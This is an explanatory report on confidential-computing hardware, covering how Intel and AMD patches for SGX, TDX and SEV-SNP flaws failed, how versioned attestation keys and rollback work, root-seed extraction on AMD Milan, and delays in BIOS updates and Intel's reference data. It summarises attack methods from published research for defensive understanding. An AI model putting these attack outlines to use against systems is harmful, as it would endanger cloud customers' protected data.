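| Rocket Lake (2021) | 2 | Stale device data, ÆPIC Leak |

The table shows which chips had each flaw before patching, so it does not mean that Skylake remained open to eight attacks. It also stops in 2022, so it omits any attacks on the newer chips discovered since then.

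Some flaws are absent from newer chips. Foreshadow affects none of the five generations from Coffee Lake Refresh onwards, and the original MDS attacks and CacheOut affect no generation after Whiskey Lake. Intel's later processors report that they are not affected by MDS, and their software no longer needs to clear the buffers. Patches for older chips also remained effective in several cases. In March 2023, defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel’s SGX and Other TEEs* reviewed Foreshadow, Plundervolt, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak, and concluded that Intel had mitigated all of them through microcode or new hardware. It also predicted that researchers would find more such bugs.

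Even the Foreshadow patch was less clearly successful than the table suggests. In August 2018, the security company Bitdefender and an independent researcher, Volodymyr Pikhur, each reported a way around it. Intel later classified both findings as MDS flaws, so the patch can be seen either as having worked until a different flaw appeared or as having failed within weeks. Either way, an attacker could again read an enclave's protected data.

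A redesign can also introduce problems. ÆPIC Leak affects only the two newest generations in the table. VUSec found that hardware changes meant to stop Meltdown, an attack from early 2018, made Coffee Lake Refresh chips more vulnerable to Fallout, one of the MDS attacks.

The same pattern continues in newer servers. In Intel's recovery table, six of the 24 advisories affect the main Xeon 6 processors, Granite Rapids, though these chips have had less time to accumulate advisories. All six date from August 2025 or later. None of the flaws in the three earlier recoveries affect Granite Rapids, either because they were never present or because Intel had fixed them in the hardware. But two of the six advisories do not affect fourth-generation Xeons, so a customer who moved from those to Granite Rapids escaped some older flaws but became exposed to new ones.

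### Three defences that needed another repair

Three defences in Intel's recovery table protect against known kinds of attack and later needed work: limits on power reporting, the protection against single-stepping in TDX, and the branch-prediction barrier. The table labels each flaw briefly but does not explain its cause, so the judgements about the power-reporting limits and the branch-prediction barrier are partly guesswork.

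**Power reporting.** Intel processors report how much energy they use so that software can manage it. In 2020, PLATYPUS used these reports to infer an enclave's secrets. Van Schaik and colleagues write that Intel responded with microcode that disabled access to the reporting interface, and made this a condition for a fully trusted attestation.

In autumn 2024 Intel issued another repair, for CVE-2024-23984, with the label "Running Average Power Limit Derivative". PLATYPUS had used the Running Average Power Limit interface. The repair covers third-, fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers. The label suggests that some version of the same leak had survived, or had returned in newer chips. This was probably a missed variant, though it could be a new fault in the same interface.

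**Single-stepping in TDX.** A malicious hypervisor can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction and take a measurement at each step. This makes other side channels much more precise, though it does not reveal the data directly. Intel built a countermeasure into TDX from the beginning.

Researchers at the University of Lübeck found flaws in that countermeasure that let them single-step a protected machine. SecurityWeek's *New CounterSEVeillance and TDXDown Attacks Target AMD and Intel TEEs* reports that they combined this attack, TDXdown, with another called StumbleStepping to recover secret signing keys. Intel fixed the single-stepping flaws as CVE-2024-27457, but rated them low in severity and considered the practical risk very small. It assigned no CVE to StumbleStepping, saying the countermeasure was never meant to stop it. This case is clearer than the power leak because the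 attackers bypassed the defence itself. But the defence was part of the original design, so TDXdown does not show that an earlier patch had failed.

**Branch-prediction barriers.** To work ahead, a processor predicts which way a program will branch, based on earlier branches. One program can therefore make the processor predict wrongly in another. Intel provides a barrier that is supposed to stop branches run before it from influencing predictions made after it.

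The barrier has needed two repairs since the start of 2024. The first, in February 2024, was for CVE-2023-38575, labelled "Incomplete Branch Prediction Barrier", which affected fourth-generation Xeons. The second, in May 2025, was for CVE-2024-28956, which affected third-generation Xeon servers and several older desktop and laptop chips, including Whiskey Lake. No chip in the table needed both repairs, so the same defence was incomplete on two different sets of chips, and the second repair does not mean that the first failed. If the fault was present in Whiskey Lake from the start, it went unrepaired there for about six years.

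The estimate of one in six is based on these four advisories. A broader count would add a fifth, "Register File Data Sampling", which Intel disclosed in February 2024. By name, it belongs to the same family as the 2019 leaks, but in this table it required a recovery only on Gemini Lake, a low-power chip, and not on servers.

Most of the TDX repairs are harder to judge. A fully updated fourth-generation server received a new TDX module in August 2025 and needed another in February 2026, after Intel disclosed that the code could read or write outside its intended memory. On another Xeon 6 processor, Sierra Forest, Intel repaired the configuration check MCHECK in May 2025 and again in August. These repairs may address unrelated bugs in the same component, which is common in software, or some may correct earlier fixes. Outsiders cannot check this for MCHECK because its code is closed.

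In 2025, the Battering RAM attack also bypassed a fix for SEV-SNP. It used physical access to get around the start-up check that AMD had added against BadRAM, a 2024 attack.

### How patches fail

The cases fall into five groups, though some could belong to more than one.

| Kind of failure | Cases | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty repair | The first buffer-clearing microcode, 2019 | On some chips it filled the buffers with old data |
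| Symptom treated | Buffer clearing, followed by CacheOut, CrossTalk and stale device data | The buffers still leaked anything that arrived by another route |
| Variant missed | TAA; the leak from arithmetic registers; probably the 2024 power leak | A different trigger or source for the same leak |
| Countermeasure bypassed | TDXdown; the branch-prediction barriers; Battering RAM | Cases that the defence did not detect or cover |
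| Fix left to application developers | Load Value Injection; StumbleStepping; CounterSEVeillance | Every program whose developer has not made the change |

Patches that treated only the symptom have had the longest-lasting consequences in this record. The same leak returned each time someone found a new way to fill the buffer, and only a redesigned chip stopped it. Missed variants are easier to prevent, because a vendor can look for them by making small changes to the examples it already has. Intel did not do this well in 2019. Its later internal checks of older chips should have made such misses less common, but the available figures are not enough to confirm that.

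In the last group, the vendor does not try to close the leak itself. In Load Value Injection, which researchers disclosed in March 2020, the attacker plants data in the leaky buffers instead of reading from them, and an enclave briefly works with that data. Intel responded mainly by changing the tools that developers use to build enclaves. An enclave that has not been rebuilt with those tools lacks this protection, even on a fully updated machine. Some microcode for MDS may help as a side effect, but van Schaik and colleagues warn that developers cannot count on it without a statement from Intel.

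AMD similarly left developers to defend against CounterSEVeillance. Researchers in Austria and Germany showed that a malicious hypervisor could run an SEV-SNP virtual machine one instruction at a time and read the processor's performance counters after each step. The counters record events such as completed instructions and cache misses, which reveal the path a program takes. SecurityWeek reports that the team extracted a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature within minutes. AMD replied that SEV-SNP does not protect these counters, and advised developers to avoid code whose behaviour depends on secrets. It planned to protect the counters in hardware starting with its Zen 5 processors, leaving older processors without that protection.

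More than half of the attack techniques in the SGX survey are ones the developer has to address. The advice is hard to follow. Specialists have written cryptographic routines that behave the same way whatever the secret is, but the survey found no adequate tool for making programs in general do this. Even careful code does not solve the whole problem, because attackers also use single-stepping to stop an enclave while its secrets are in memory, and then read them with another attack.

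The clinic has even less control if it rents a confidential virtual machine. It would need every library that handles its patients' records or its keys to follow AMD's advice, and other people wrote most of that code.

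## How does a patched chip prove that it has been patched, and can the proof be forged?

The clinic needs proof of the patch level that a dishonest cloud company cannot fake. A version number in the attestation report is only as reliable as the key that signs the report. If old and new firmware use the same key, an attacker can break the old version, take the key, and sign a report that contains the newest version number.

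### One key for every version

AMD's early SEV had this weakness. Each processor derived a single attestation key from a secret in the chip, and the key stayed the same whatever firmware the processor ran. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) used a flaw in the firmware's signature check to run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor in AMD's first EPYC server processors, codenamed Naples. They read out the keys of three processors, and signatures made with those keys passed as genuine when checked against AMD's certificates.

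AMD had already repaired the fault in newer firmware. But the processor would load any firmware that AMD had signed, including the faulty versions, so the researchers could undo the repair by loading an old version, a technique called rollback. A customer could set a minimum firmware version for its virtual machine, but the firmware itself enforced that minimum, and altered firmware could report any version.

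A key from any SEV processor was enough to pass off an ordinary server as a protected one. Buhren and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider might do this to save money while still charging customers extra for SEV. Without encryption, the provider can store identical pieces of several customers' memory just once.

Their attack on migration worked even against a server with no flaws. If a customer allowed its virtual machine to move between servers, a rogue administrator could tell the server to send the virtual machine to a fake destination. The server would check the destination's key, find it genuine, and export the virtual machine's memory in a form the administrator could decrypt.

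AMD told the researchers that it could make the chips reject the key that signed the old firmware. The researchers checked ten BIOS files from five motherboard makers and found no evidence that AMD had done this. Doing so would have been only a partial remedy, because any attestation key an attacker had already extracted would have stayed valid for the life of the processor.

In 2016 AMD presented attestation as a way for customers to make sure that the hypervisor had not interfered when SEV started. But AMD later described the early versions of SEV as protection against a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that might have exploitable bugs but whose owner meant no harm. That description put a dishonest cloud company out of scope.

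### AMD's hash chain

Buhren and colleagues proposed that AMD derive the key from the firmware's version as well as the chip's secret. A few months later, AMD presented SEV-SNP, which works on this principle. Each chip has a different attestation key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, for every combination of patch levels.

The scheme depends on a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The chip contains a secret root seed. If H is the hash function and S(i) is the seed for version i, each seed is the hash of the seed one version higher:

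S(i−1) = H(S(i))

The root seed is at the top of this chain, at version 255, the highest the scheme allows. When the server starts, the boot ROM, which is permanent code in the chip, reads the version number of the firmware it is about to load. It hashes the root seed repeatedly until it reaches that version, and passes only the result to the firmware. It then blocks the firmware from reading the root seed until the next restart.

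Suppose that version 5 has a serious flaw, which AMD repairs in version 8. Version 8 receives S(8), and version 5 receives S(5), which is three hashes further down:

- S(7) = H(S(8))
- S(6) = H(S(7))
- S(5) = H(S(6))

An attacker who rolls the server back to version 5 and breaks it learns S(5). They can hash it to get S(4), S(3) and earlier secrets, but those belong to even older versions. To get S(8), they would have to reverse the hash three times. The attacker can therefore sign reports as version 5 but not as version 8, and a clinic that requires version 8 will reject the version 5 reports. The server can still load the old firmware, which remains vulnerable.

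AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute an older version's key, so that a cloud company can install an update before all its customers are ready to accept the new version.

The real scheme is a little more complicated because several components have version numbers. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) worked it out from the firmware in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. The chip goes down one chain for the boot loader, uses the result as the start of the next component's chain, and continues through to the microcode. Someone who has broken an old version of an early component can therefore pick any numbers for the later ones, including 255 for the microcode. The researchers don't count this as a flaw, because the old component's low number is still part of the key. But it means the clinic has to check every number, because a high microcode version proves nothing if the boot loader is old.

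The key also depends on the version number attached to the firmware, not on what the firmware does. This is harmless as long as the chip runs only firmware that AMD has signed. The 2021 team used a physical attack to make the boot ROM accept their own firmware, which they labelled version 255. The boot ROM gave this firmware the seed for version 255, and from that seed the team computed the chip's keys for every possible version.

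*One Glitch to Rule Them All* proposes mixing a hash of the firmware into the key, so that altered firmware would get a useless key. But new firmware could then no longer produce the keys of older versions, and AMD could no longer publish several releases under one security version number.

Anyone with the root seed can go down the chain as the boot ROM does, stop at any point, and sign as version 5, version 8 or a version that AMD has not written yet. AMD shuts out a broken release by raising the version number, but this does not stop someone who has the root seed.

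### What the clinic should look for in a report

An SEV-SNP report contains several sets of version numbers, and they do not all carry the same weight. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, explains the three main ones:

- The current version is the firmware now running, which may be an update that the host is still trying out.
- The committed version is the lowest that the host can still go back to by the normal update route.
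- The reported version is the one that goes into the attestation key. The host may set it lower than the committed version, but not higher.

Powell advises customers to ask whether the committed version fixes the flaws they care about. That is reasonable if genuine, unbroken firmware wrote the report, but of the two versions, only the reported one affects the signing key. An attacker with the key for version 5 could validly sign a report that gives 5 as the reported version and 8 as the committed one. The clinic should therefore set a minimum for the reported version too, even though this will reject some honest hosts that report a lower version for the sake of other customers.

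The report also includes the versions in use when the virtual machine started. This matters if the host updated its firmware later, because the update cannot protect anything an attacker had already read.

To set these minimums, the clinic has to know which version contains which repair. AMD publishes this for some flaws. For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives the lowest microcode version customers should accept on most of the affected processors. For a flaw that AMD repaired in December 2025, the table of repairs in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* points to a single yes-or-no bit in the report. This bit is weaker evidence than a version number, because an attacker who had taken the key from unrepaired firmware could sign a report with the bit set to "yes" unless AMD also raised a version number. AMD considers this flaw out of scope because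 exploiting it requires physical access.

### Intel's keys

Intel also ties its keys to patch levels. An SGX processor contains a root provisioning key, of which Intel keeps a copy, and a root sealing key, which Intel says it does not keep. Software cannot read either key. When an enclave requests a key through a special instruction, the processor computes it from a root key, the enclave's identity and the processor's security version. The enclave can also get the key for an older version, which it needs to open data it stored before an update, but it cannot get the key for a newer version.

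One of Intel's own enclaves, the provisioning certification enclave, uses this instruction to get a signing key that is different for each chip and patch level. It uses that key to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. Intel's certificate for the signing key lists the patch levels that the key belongs to.

In the earlier example, an attacker might take the signing key from a chip at version 5. Intel then repairs the flaw in version 8, and the patched chip derives a new signing key, for which Intel issues a new certificate. The stolen key still makes valid signatures, but its certificate lists version 5. When the clinic looks up that version in Intel's list of patch levels, it finds the status "OutOfDate" and can refuse the machine.

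In TDX, the processor writes the TDX module's version into the report that the quoting enclave signs. The signing key does not depend on that version, so anyone with a current key can sign a report with any module version. A customer can therefore rely on the version number only if the processor and the quoting enclave are sound.

Versioned keys protect against flaws that the vendor has already repaired, but they did not stop SGAxe, which took its key from a fully patched machine. In such a case, versioning helps only after the vendor repairs the flaw and raises the version, which gives patched machines new keys that the attacker does not have.

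In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that his team had extracted both root keys from an Intel Gemini Lake chip, a family made for cheap computers. Intel replied that the researchers had physical access to machines without the latest protections and had exploited flaws that Intel had patched as early as 2017. It added that the extracted key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would endanger only the machine it came from.

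The last point is right about stored data, which depends on the individual chip's keys, but it is less reassuring about attestation. Unless a customer accepts only particular chips, an attacker could use a working root key from one cheap computer to make a fake enclave anywhere pass as genuine.

### The root seed of EPYC Milan

AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, codenamed Milan, were the first with SEV-SNP and versioned keys. The 2021 attack had already extracted a Milan root seed, but it required soldering wires to the motherboard, and AMD excludes such attacks from its threat model. In May 2026, Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences extracted one with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how they combined two flaws, which they named MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. MilanLaunchy lets an attacker run code on the security processor under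 old firmware, and BadFuse lets the attacker use that access to obtain the root seed.

MilanLaunchy exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed and patched in 2021. AMD used to ship Milan's security firmware encrypted, and its signature covered the encrypted file instead of the decrypted code. An attacker who could interfere with the decryption could change the code without invalidating the signature. Milan checks for such interference, but the check relies on a secret shared by all Milan chips, so an attacker who extracts the secret from one chip can defeat the check on all of them.

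AMD's 2021 repair could not remove the flaw, because the flaw is in the permanent boot ROM. Instead, AMD stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the boot loader's version number. An attacker can still load the old firmware and break it, but the hash chain works as intended, and the boot ROM passes on only the seed for the old version. Shen and Qin agree that this repair was sound within its limits.

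BadFuse bypassed the hash chain by obtaining the root seed. The boot ROM stops the firmware from reading the seed, but on Milan the firmware could still alter some of the chip's permanent settings. Shen and Qin found two separate ways to get the seed by altering these settings. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that do not exist yet.

The attacker needs full control of the host's software and must be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do on many servers through the remote management system. AMD treats the host's BIOS and hypervisor as malicious in its threat model, so SEV-SNP is supposed to resist this attacker. The attacker has to carry out the attack only once per chip, and can do so before any customer uses the chip.

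### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported the two flaws three months apart, and AMD treated them differently.

| Date (2026) | MilanLaunchy | BadFuse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Researchers report it to AMD | |
| 20 January | AMD sets publication for 24 February | |
| 30 January | AMD asks to postpone to 12 May, because the flaw also affects some workstation processors | |
| 8 April | | Researchers report it to AMD |
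| 29 April | | AMD replies that no action is needed |
| 12 May | AMD publishes a security brief | |

In its brief *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it is not possible on modern firmware. AMD offers no new firmware for the affected workstation processors, the Threadripper PRO 5000 WX series, and recommends protecting the memory chip that stores the firmware. The brief does not mention BadFuse.

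AMD told the researchers that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on BadFuse. The expert reasoned that an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

Shen and Qin confirmed that BadFuse depends on old firmware, but this does not support AMD's conclusion. A versioned key is useful only when someone has already broken an old version. Otherwise, the single fixed key of early SEV would have been good enough. AMD's white paper says the design ensures that "a given TCB version cannot fake being a newer TCB". BadFuse lets old firmware do this, so it breaks AMD's promise.

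The 2021 repair also doesn't stop an attacker from starting the attack. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on modern firmware, but the attacker can load the vulnerable version, which Milan processors still accept. The repair protected customers because their reports would show the old version, but the reports no longer show it once the attacker has the root seed.

AMD's reply makes more sense as a judgement about what it can still do for these chips. Updating the newest firmware cannot stop someone who loads the old version. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin suggest, such as write protection for the area that holds the seed, need new hardware or a new boot ROM. AMD could perhaps withdraw trust from the old firmware's signing key, as it told Buhren and colleagues it could do on Naples. But a dishonest operator would not apply that change, and it would not invalidate seeds that attackers already had.

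AMD also warns in its white paper that it is describing goals, not guarantees. Even so, it could have told customers that a report from a Milan server no longer proves the patch level if the operator may be hostile. A customer who reads only the brief will conclude that updated firmware solves the problem.

Newer processors are better protected, but it is unclear by how much. The fourth and fifth generations, Genoa and Turin, also check the firmware after decrypting it, so MilanLaunchy does not work on them. Shen and Qin claim BadFuse only for Milan. Even if the newer chips have the same weakness, an attacker would need another way to run code on their security processors. Such a way may exist, since AMD's May 2026 bulletin included a flaw that could let an administrator do this.

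### EntrySign: a weak check on the updates themselves

Versioned keys also depend on the processor accepting updates only from its maker. In February 2025, AMD and Google disclosed a flaw called EntrySign, which let an administrator load microcode that AMD had not written.

To sign a long file, a vendor normally reduces it to a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint. The function that makes the fingerprint must be a secure hash, so that nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. According to Google's account, as reported on the security mailing list Openwall (2025), AMD used CMAC instead. CMAC is meant for two parties who share a secret key, and anyone who knows that key can construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

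Every processor needs the key to check its updates, so the key could never have been a well-kept secret. It was already public, because AMD had used an example key from a document by NIST, the American standards agency, since the first Zen processors of 2017, according to TechSpot. The researchers could therefore write their own microcode and make AMD's checks accept it.

Malicious microcode can undermine almost any protection that runs on the main cores. AMD warned that an attacker could use it to read and alter the contents of a customer's confidential virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw's severity as high, at 7.2. The first announcement covered processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025.

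AMD repaired the flaw with new microcode that made the processor check later updates properly. For some servers, it also issued new SEV firmware that made the repair visible in attestation. AMD sent both to the makers of Milan and Genoa servers in December 2024, before the public announcement. It told customers with these servers to look for a particular version of the SEV firmware, although the flaw was in the microcode check. AMD probably chose the firmware version because a processor running malicious microcode could report a false microcode version. The SEV firmware runs on the separate security processor, so its version number is better evidence.

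When the flaw became public, someone on Openwall asked whether an attacker could bypass the repair by restoring an older version. The reply was "I'm not sure yet", along with a complaint that AMD had been very hard to deal with. This is a serious worry for an ordinary computer, because an administrator who can restore the old BIOS can also restore the weak check. A remote SEV-SNP customer is better protected, because if the operator restores the old BIOS, the server cannot produce the attestation key for the newer firmware. On Milan, that protection now holds only if nobody has extracted the root seed.

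The repair also prevents some servers from loading later updates. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that machines with an old BIOS cannot verify microcode in the new signature format. AMD lets them load a last compatible version from October 2025, but they cannot load anything newer until someone updates the BIOS. Until then, the server stays open to any microcode flaw that AMD repairs after October 2025, even if its operating system installs every update.

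EntrySign did less permanent damage than BadFuse because AMD could change the weak check through an update, and the repair has its own version number that customers can require.

### Refusing old versions on phones

The simplest defence against rollback is for the device to store a counter that only goes up and reject any software whose security version is below it. Milan has no such protection for its boot loader, but many phones have it for trusted applications, the small programs that run inside Arm TrustZone and handle things like fingerprints and payment keys.

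The phone makers have not used it consistently. In *Spill the TeA*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper, Marcel Busch, Philipp Mao and Mathias Payer collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images by the five most common Android phone makers. They identified 37 vulnerabilities in these applications and checked whether the makers had blocked the flawed versions. They found severe gaps across the industry, and they broke into two different TEEs on fully updated phones by loading old applications.

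The study also found a drawback to raising the counters. When one maker raises a counter, attackers can infer that the previous version had a serious flaw. Other makers may use the same code and not have repaired the flaw yet.

Rollback protection failed differently on phones and servers. Phones had a suitable mechanism, but their makers often did not raise the counter after a repair. AMD raised the version number on its server chips, but the mechanism behind it had a flaw.

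### Secrets that no update can restore

How much harm a stolen secret does depends mostly on where it sits in the derivation.

| Stolen secret | What a thief can forge | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD seed or Intel signing key for one patch level | Reports from that chip at that level; with an AMD seed, lower levels too | A repair with a higher version number, if customers then refuse the old one |
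| The fixed attestation key of early SEV | Reports from that chip for any version | Replacing the chip |
| AMD root seed or Intel root provisioning key | Reports from that chip for any version, including future ones | Replacing the chip |
| The vendor's private key for issuing certificates | Certificates for chips that do not exist | New root certificates for the whole product line |

A chip's root seed cannot change after manufacture, so no firmware update can make a Milan processor trustworthy again once someone has extracted its seed. The only remedy is to refuse that chip. Each report includes the chip's identity, so customers can do this if they know which chips to refuse.

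AMD apparently cannot revoke the certificate of a single chip. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a public list of revoked certificates. Such lists identify each certificate by its serial number, but AMD gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero. The list can revoke certificates higher up the chain, which would cut off a whole generation of processors. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a compromised chip, but for up to seven years an attacker could keep using any they had already downloaded.

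The specification allows certificates for versions that AMD has not yet released, so that cloud companies can download them before an update arrives. According to another passage, however, the server rejects requests for such certificates. If the server does issue them, an attacker with a chip's root seed can collect valid certificates for future patch levels before AMD knows that the chip is compromised.

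AMD also generates each certificate only on request and does not store it. To do this for any chip at any patch level, the company must be able to compute the matching key, which implies that it keeps a copy of each chip's seed or something equivalent. Intel likewise keeps a copy of its root provisioning keys. Anyone who stole either company's copies could forge reports for every chip they cover, without access to the servers containing those chips.

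## How long does it take before patches reach machines and unpatched ones are refused?

Versioned keys let the clinic tell a patched server from an unpatched one. This only helps once the cloud company has installed the patch and the clinic refuses servers without it. Each step can take months, and attackers can read about the flaw in the meantime.

### One fix from report to refusal

During the joint review of TDX in 2025, Google's engineers found a serious flaw in live migration. When a confidential virtual machine moves, the receiving server imports its settings in pieces. One setting controls whether the host may debug the virtual machine, which would let the host read all of the machine's memory. The TDX module checked this setting when it arrived but not again at the end of the import, so a malicious host could change it in between. Intel's repair stops the host from changing the settings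 outside the import process once an import has begun.

Swidowski and colleagues give most of the dates for this flaw, CVE-2025-30513, and Intel's recovery schedule gives the last one.

| Stage | Who controls it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder and Intel | Google found and reported the flaw between April and September 2025 |
| Repair | Intel | Intel supplied new TDX modules between September and December 2025 |
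| BIOS release | The board maker | Not needed, because the host can load a TDX module itself |
| Testing, installation and any restart | The server's owner | Each cloud company needed several months |
| Publication, new certificates and reference data | Intel | 10 February 2026 |
| Refusal of old machines | The customer, or Intel's default if the customer doesn't choose | From 10 February 2026 on request, otherwise from 10 February 2027 |

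Many repairs involve more partners than this one did. Intel (2023) explains that operating-system vendors, cloud companies and independent firmware companies often have to test its updates and build them into their own products. Microcode delivered through the BIOS also depends on the board maker.

Intel chose the publication date, and Google kept to it. Intel waited until February for two reasons. The TDX module has so much power over a server that a faulty update could disrupt a cloud company's whole service, so each company has to test the update and introduce it gradually. Customers also need time to change the patch levels they accept, or their programs may stop working when the servers change.

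Google's customers were not exposed to this flaw because Google had not switched on live migration for their machines. Before the fix arrived, customers elsewhere could protect themselves by checking their attestation reports, which show whether a virtual machine is allowed to migrate. But a customer who relies on Intel's default and skips this check could accept a vulnerable server until February 2027, 16 months after the review ended.

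### How long board makers took

The best measurements of the BIOS stage are several years old. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The makers' release notes were inconsistent, so the team searched the update files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which around 5,300 were a product's first fix for one of six SGX flaws that undermined attestation.

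They also timed how quickly microcode in general reached BIOS updates, whether or not it fixed a security flaw.

| What they timed | Fastest maker's median | Slowest maker's median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for the six SGX flaws | 25 days (HP) | 125 days (Lenovo) | 52 days |
| All Intel microcode | 37 days (HP and MSI) | 329 days (Lenovo) | 61 days |
| All AMD microcode | Just over 70 days (MSI) | 1,043 days (Lenovo) | 98 days |

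For the SGX fixes, the median of the six makers' medians was 52 days, so at a typical maker, half the products that received a fix waited longer than about seven weeks. Some product lines had the fix before the flaw became public, while others took many months.

Board makers have reason to be careful because a bad BIOS update can leave a computer unable to start. Ordinary software vendors are much faster. Van Schaik and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 78.8% of software CVEs had a fix by the day they became public.

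The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The delay for SGX is measured from when the flaw becomes public, and board makers may already have had the fix for weeks. The delay for microcode in general is measured from when that microcode first appears in any vendor's BIOS. The researchers conclude that security fixes spread faster than other microcode, which is plausible, but the different starting points could account for some of the gap. They also suspect that their method exaggerated Lenovo's delay for AMD microcode, and they do not explain the difference between Intel and AMD.

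In a 2023 talk about the *SGX.Fail* research, Genkin and Garman gave a range of 37 to 329 days for BIOS releases after major SGX flaws. In the paper, that range covers all Intel microcode, and the range for the SGX fixes is 25 to 125 days.

These numbers probably make the situation look better than it was. The study counts only products that eventually received a fix, and its data cannot show how many never did. It relies on the makers' own upload dates, and some makers had deleted old updates. It also measures the delay only until the update becomes available for download. Someone then has to install it, usually by hand, and the study could not measure how many people did.

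The study is also a poor guide to today's cloud servers because its data end in 2022 and come from makers that sell many ordinary desktops and laptops. A cloud company has staff to install updates and may receive them before publication, but it must also test each update across a large fleet without interrupting its customers. The "several months" that Swidowski and colleagues report is an estimate for cloud companies in general, and the delay wouldn't harm the clinic if it all fell before publication. The clinic would need to know how many servers still lacked a fix when the flaw became public, and how long after that they remained unpatched.

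### The xAPIC delay of 2022

Customers could not always refuse unpatched machines. On 9 August 2022, Intel and outside researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, an attack that reads enclave data through the chip's interrupt controller, the xAPIC. Two months later, van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel's attestation service still reported vulnerable machines as "trusted".

Intel planned to carry out the TCB recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After the researchers reported their findings, it brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, which was 112 days after disclosure. For some popular servers and desktops, the recovery did not come until January 2023.

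The delay weakened the case for trusting attestation. The researchers bought a server with a vulnerable chip, which Intel's service accepted, and used it to extract the master secret of the Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX for privacy. Requiring a "trusted" result would not have protected a careful customer, because the vulnerable server had one.

An earlier recovery that year was delayed even longer. Intel had planned to start enforcing it on 19 July 2022, but the updates caused functional problems on some products, so it set a new deadline of 18 April 2023, nine months later. Intel said the problems did not make the security fixes less effective. The strongest practical reason for not refusing old machines immediately is that the first version of a patch may break something, and an operator that has to withdraw it shouldn't lose all its customers.

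Intel still sometimes publishes a fix before it is ready to enforce it. In a more recent advisory, Intel tells customers to install microcode that is already public, but says only that a TCB recovery "is planned". Until that recovery happens, Intel's reference data do not flag machines without the fix.

### Intel's 12-month default

The clinic checks a server's patch levels against Intel's signed list, known as reference data. Intel currently provides new reference data on the day of publication to anyone who requests the "early" version, and 12 months later to anyone who requests the "standard" version or doesn't specify one.

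The delay used to be much shorter. In guidance updated in August 2023, Intel put it at about six to eight weeks. For the March 2024 recovery, Intel kept the old reference data valid for up to six months after disclosing the flaws, and it extended this to 12 months for the November 2024 recovery (Beekman, 2025, *Act now*).

Intel lists these dates for the three latest recoveries in its table:

| Recovery | Available on request | Becomes the default |
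|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Suppose the clinic checked a server on 1 June 2026 using the default. It would have compared the server with recovery 19, although recovery 20 had been public for 293 days and recovery 21 for 111. An attacker could have read about all of these flaws while the clinic's software still reported an unpatched server as "UpToDate".

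For servers with the main fourth-generation Xeon chip, the gap was even longer. Recovery 19 contained no fixes for that chip, so the default effectively required only the fixes from recovery 18, from autumn 2024. A server last patched in November 2024 could therefore still pass as up to date 18 months later without the repairs in six newer advisories, including the repair for the migration flaw that Google had found.

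Recovery 20 became the default on 12 August 2026. The day before, Intel (2026) had disclosed another set of flaws in the TDX module, rated high severity. As long as Intel keeps finding flaws at this rate, its default will be at least one recovery behind.

A customer has more options than the newest data and data that are a year old. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, explains that each recovery has a number and that customers can request the data for a particular one. On 1 June 2026, the clinic could have asked for the data for recovery 20 if its cloud company had not finished installing recovery 21.

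### Old lists with valid signatures

The overlap between old and new data created a second problem, because a dishonest operator could leave a server unpatched and use the old data to show it as up to date. The clinic may get its reference data from a cache that the cloud company runs, and Intel's own guidance suggests delaying updates to such a cache as the easiest way to give operators more time. Intel signs both the old data and the new, and both are valid. According to Beekman, a customer who checked only Intel's signature could not tell which was newer.

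This mattered less when the valid lists were at most six weeks apart. Once the gap grew to 12 months, an operator could delay a security fix for a year without the customer noticing. Beekman's company, Fortanix, reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing signed information about the current recovery numbers so customers could recognise an old list.

Customers are protected only if their software checks that number. Fortanix sells confidential-computing products and advertises that it has already made the change, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Intel's forum post confirms the 12-month delay and the new recovery numbers, and the weakness follows from having two valid lists.

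Expiry dates on the reference data are a weak safeguard. The data usually expire after 30 days, but Intel may extend that period to give operators more time, and its verification software lets customers accept expired data. Customers can also use the software to set a stricter rule, such as refusing any server whose patch level is more than 60 days behind.

### Is the delay justified?

Intel argues that declaring machines out of date immediately could deny service to a large share of a customer's users, who might not have had a chance to update. This was a particular problem on personal computers, because application developers often had no control over their users' machines, and the users might not know how to update a BIOS. The maker of PowerDVD, a program for playing films, accepted outdated machines.

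Developers also disagreed about the grace period, with some wanting a longer one, some a shorter one, and some none at all. Under Intel's first attestation system, every check went through Intel's own service, so Intel had to apply the same grace period to everyone. Genkin and Garman also criticize a single service that "lumps everyone in the same boat". The present system is better in this respect because each customer can set its own policy.

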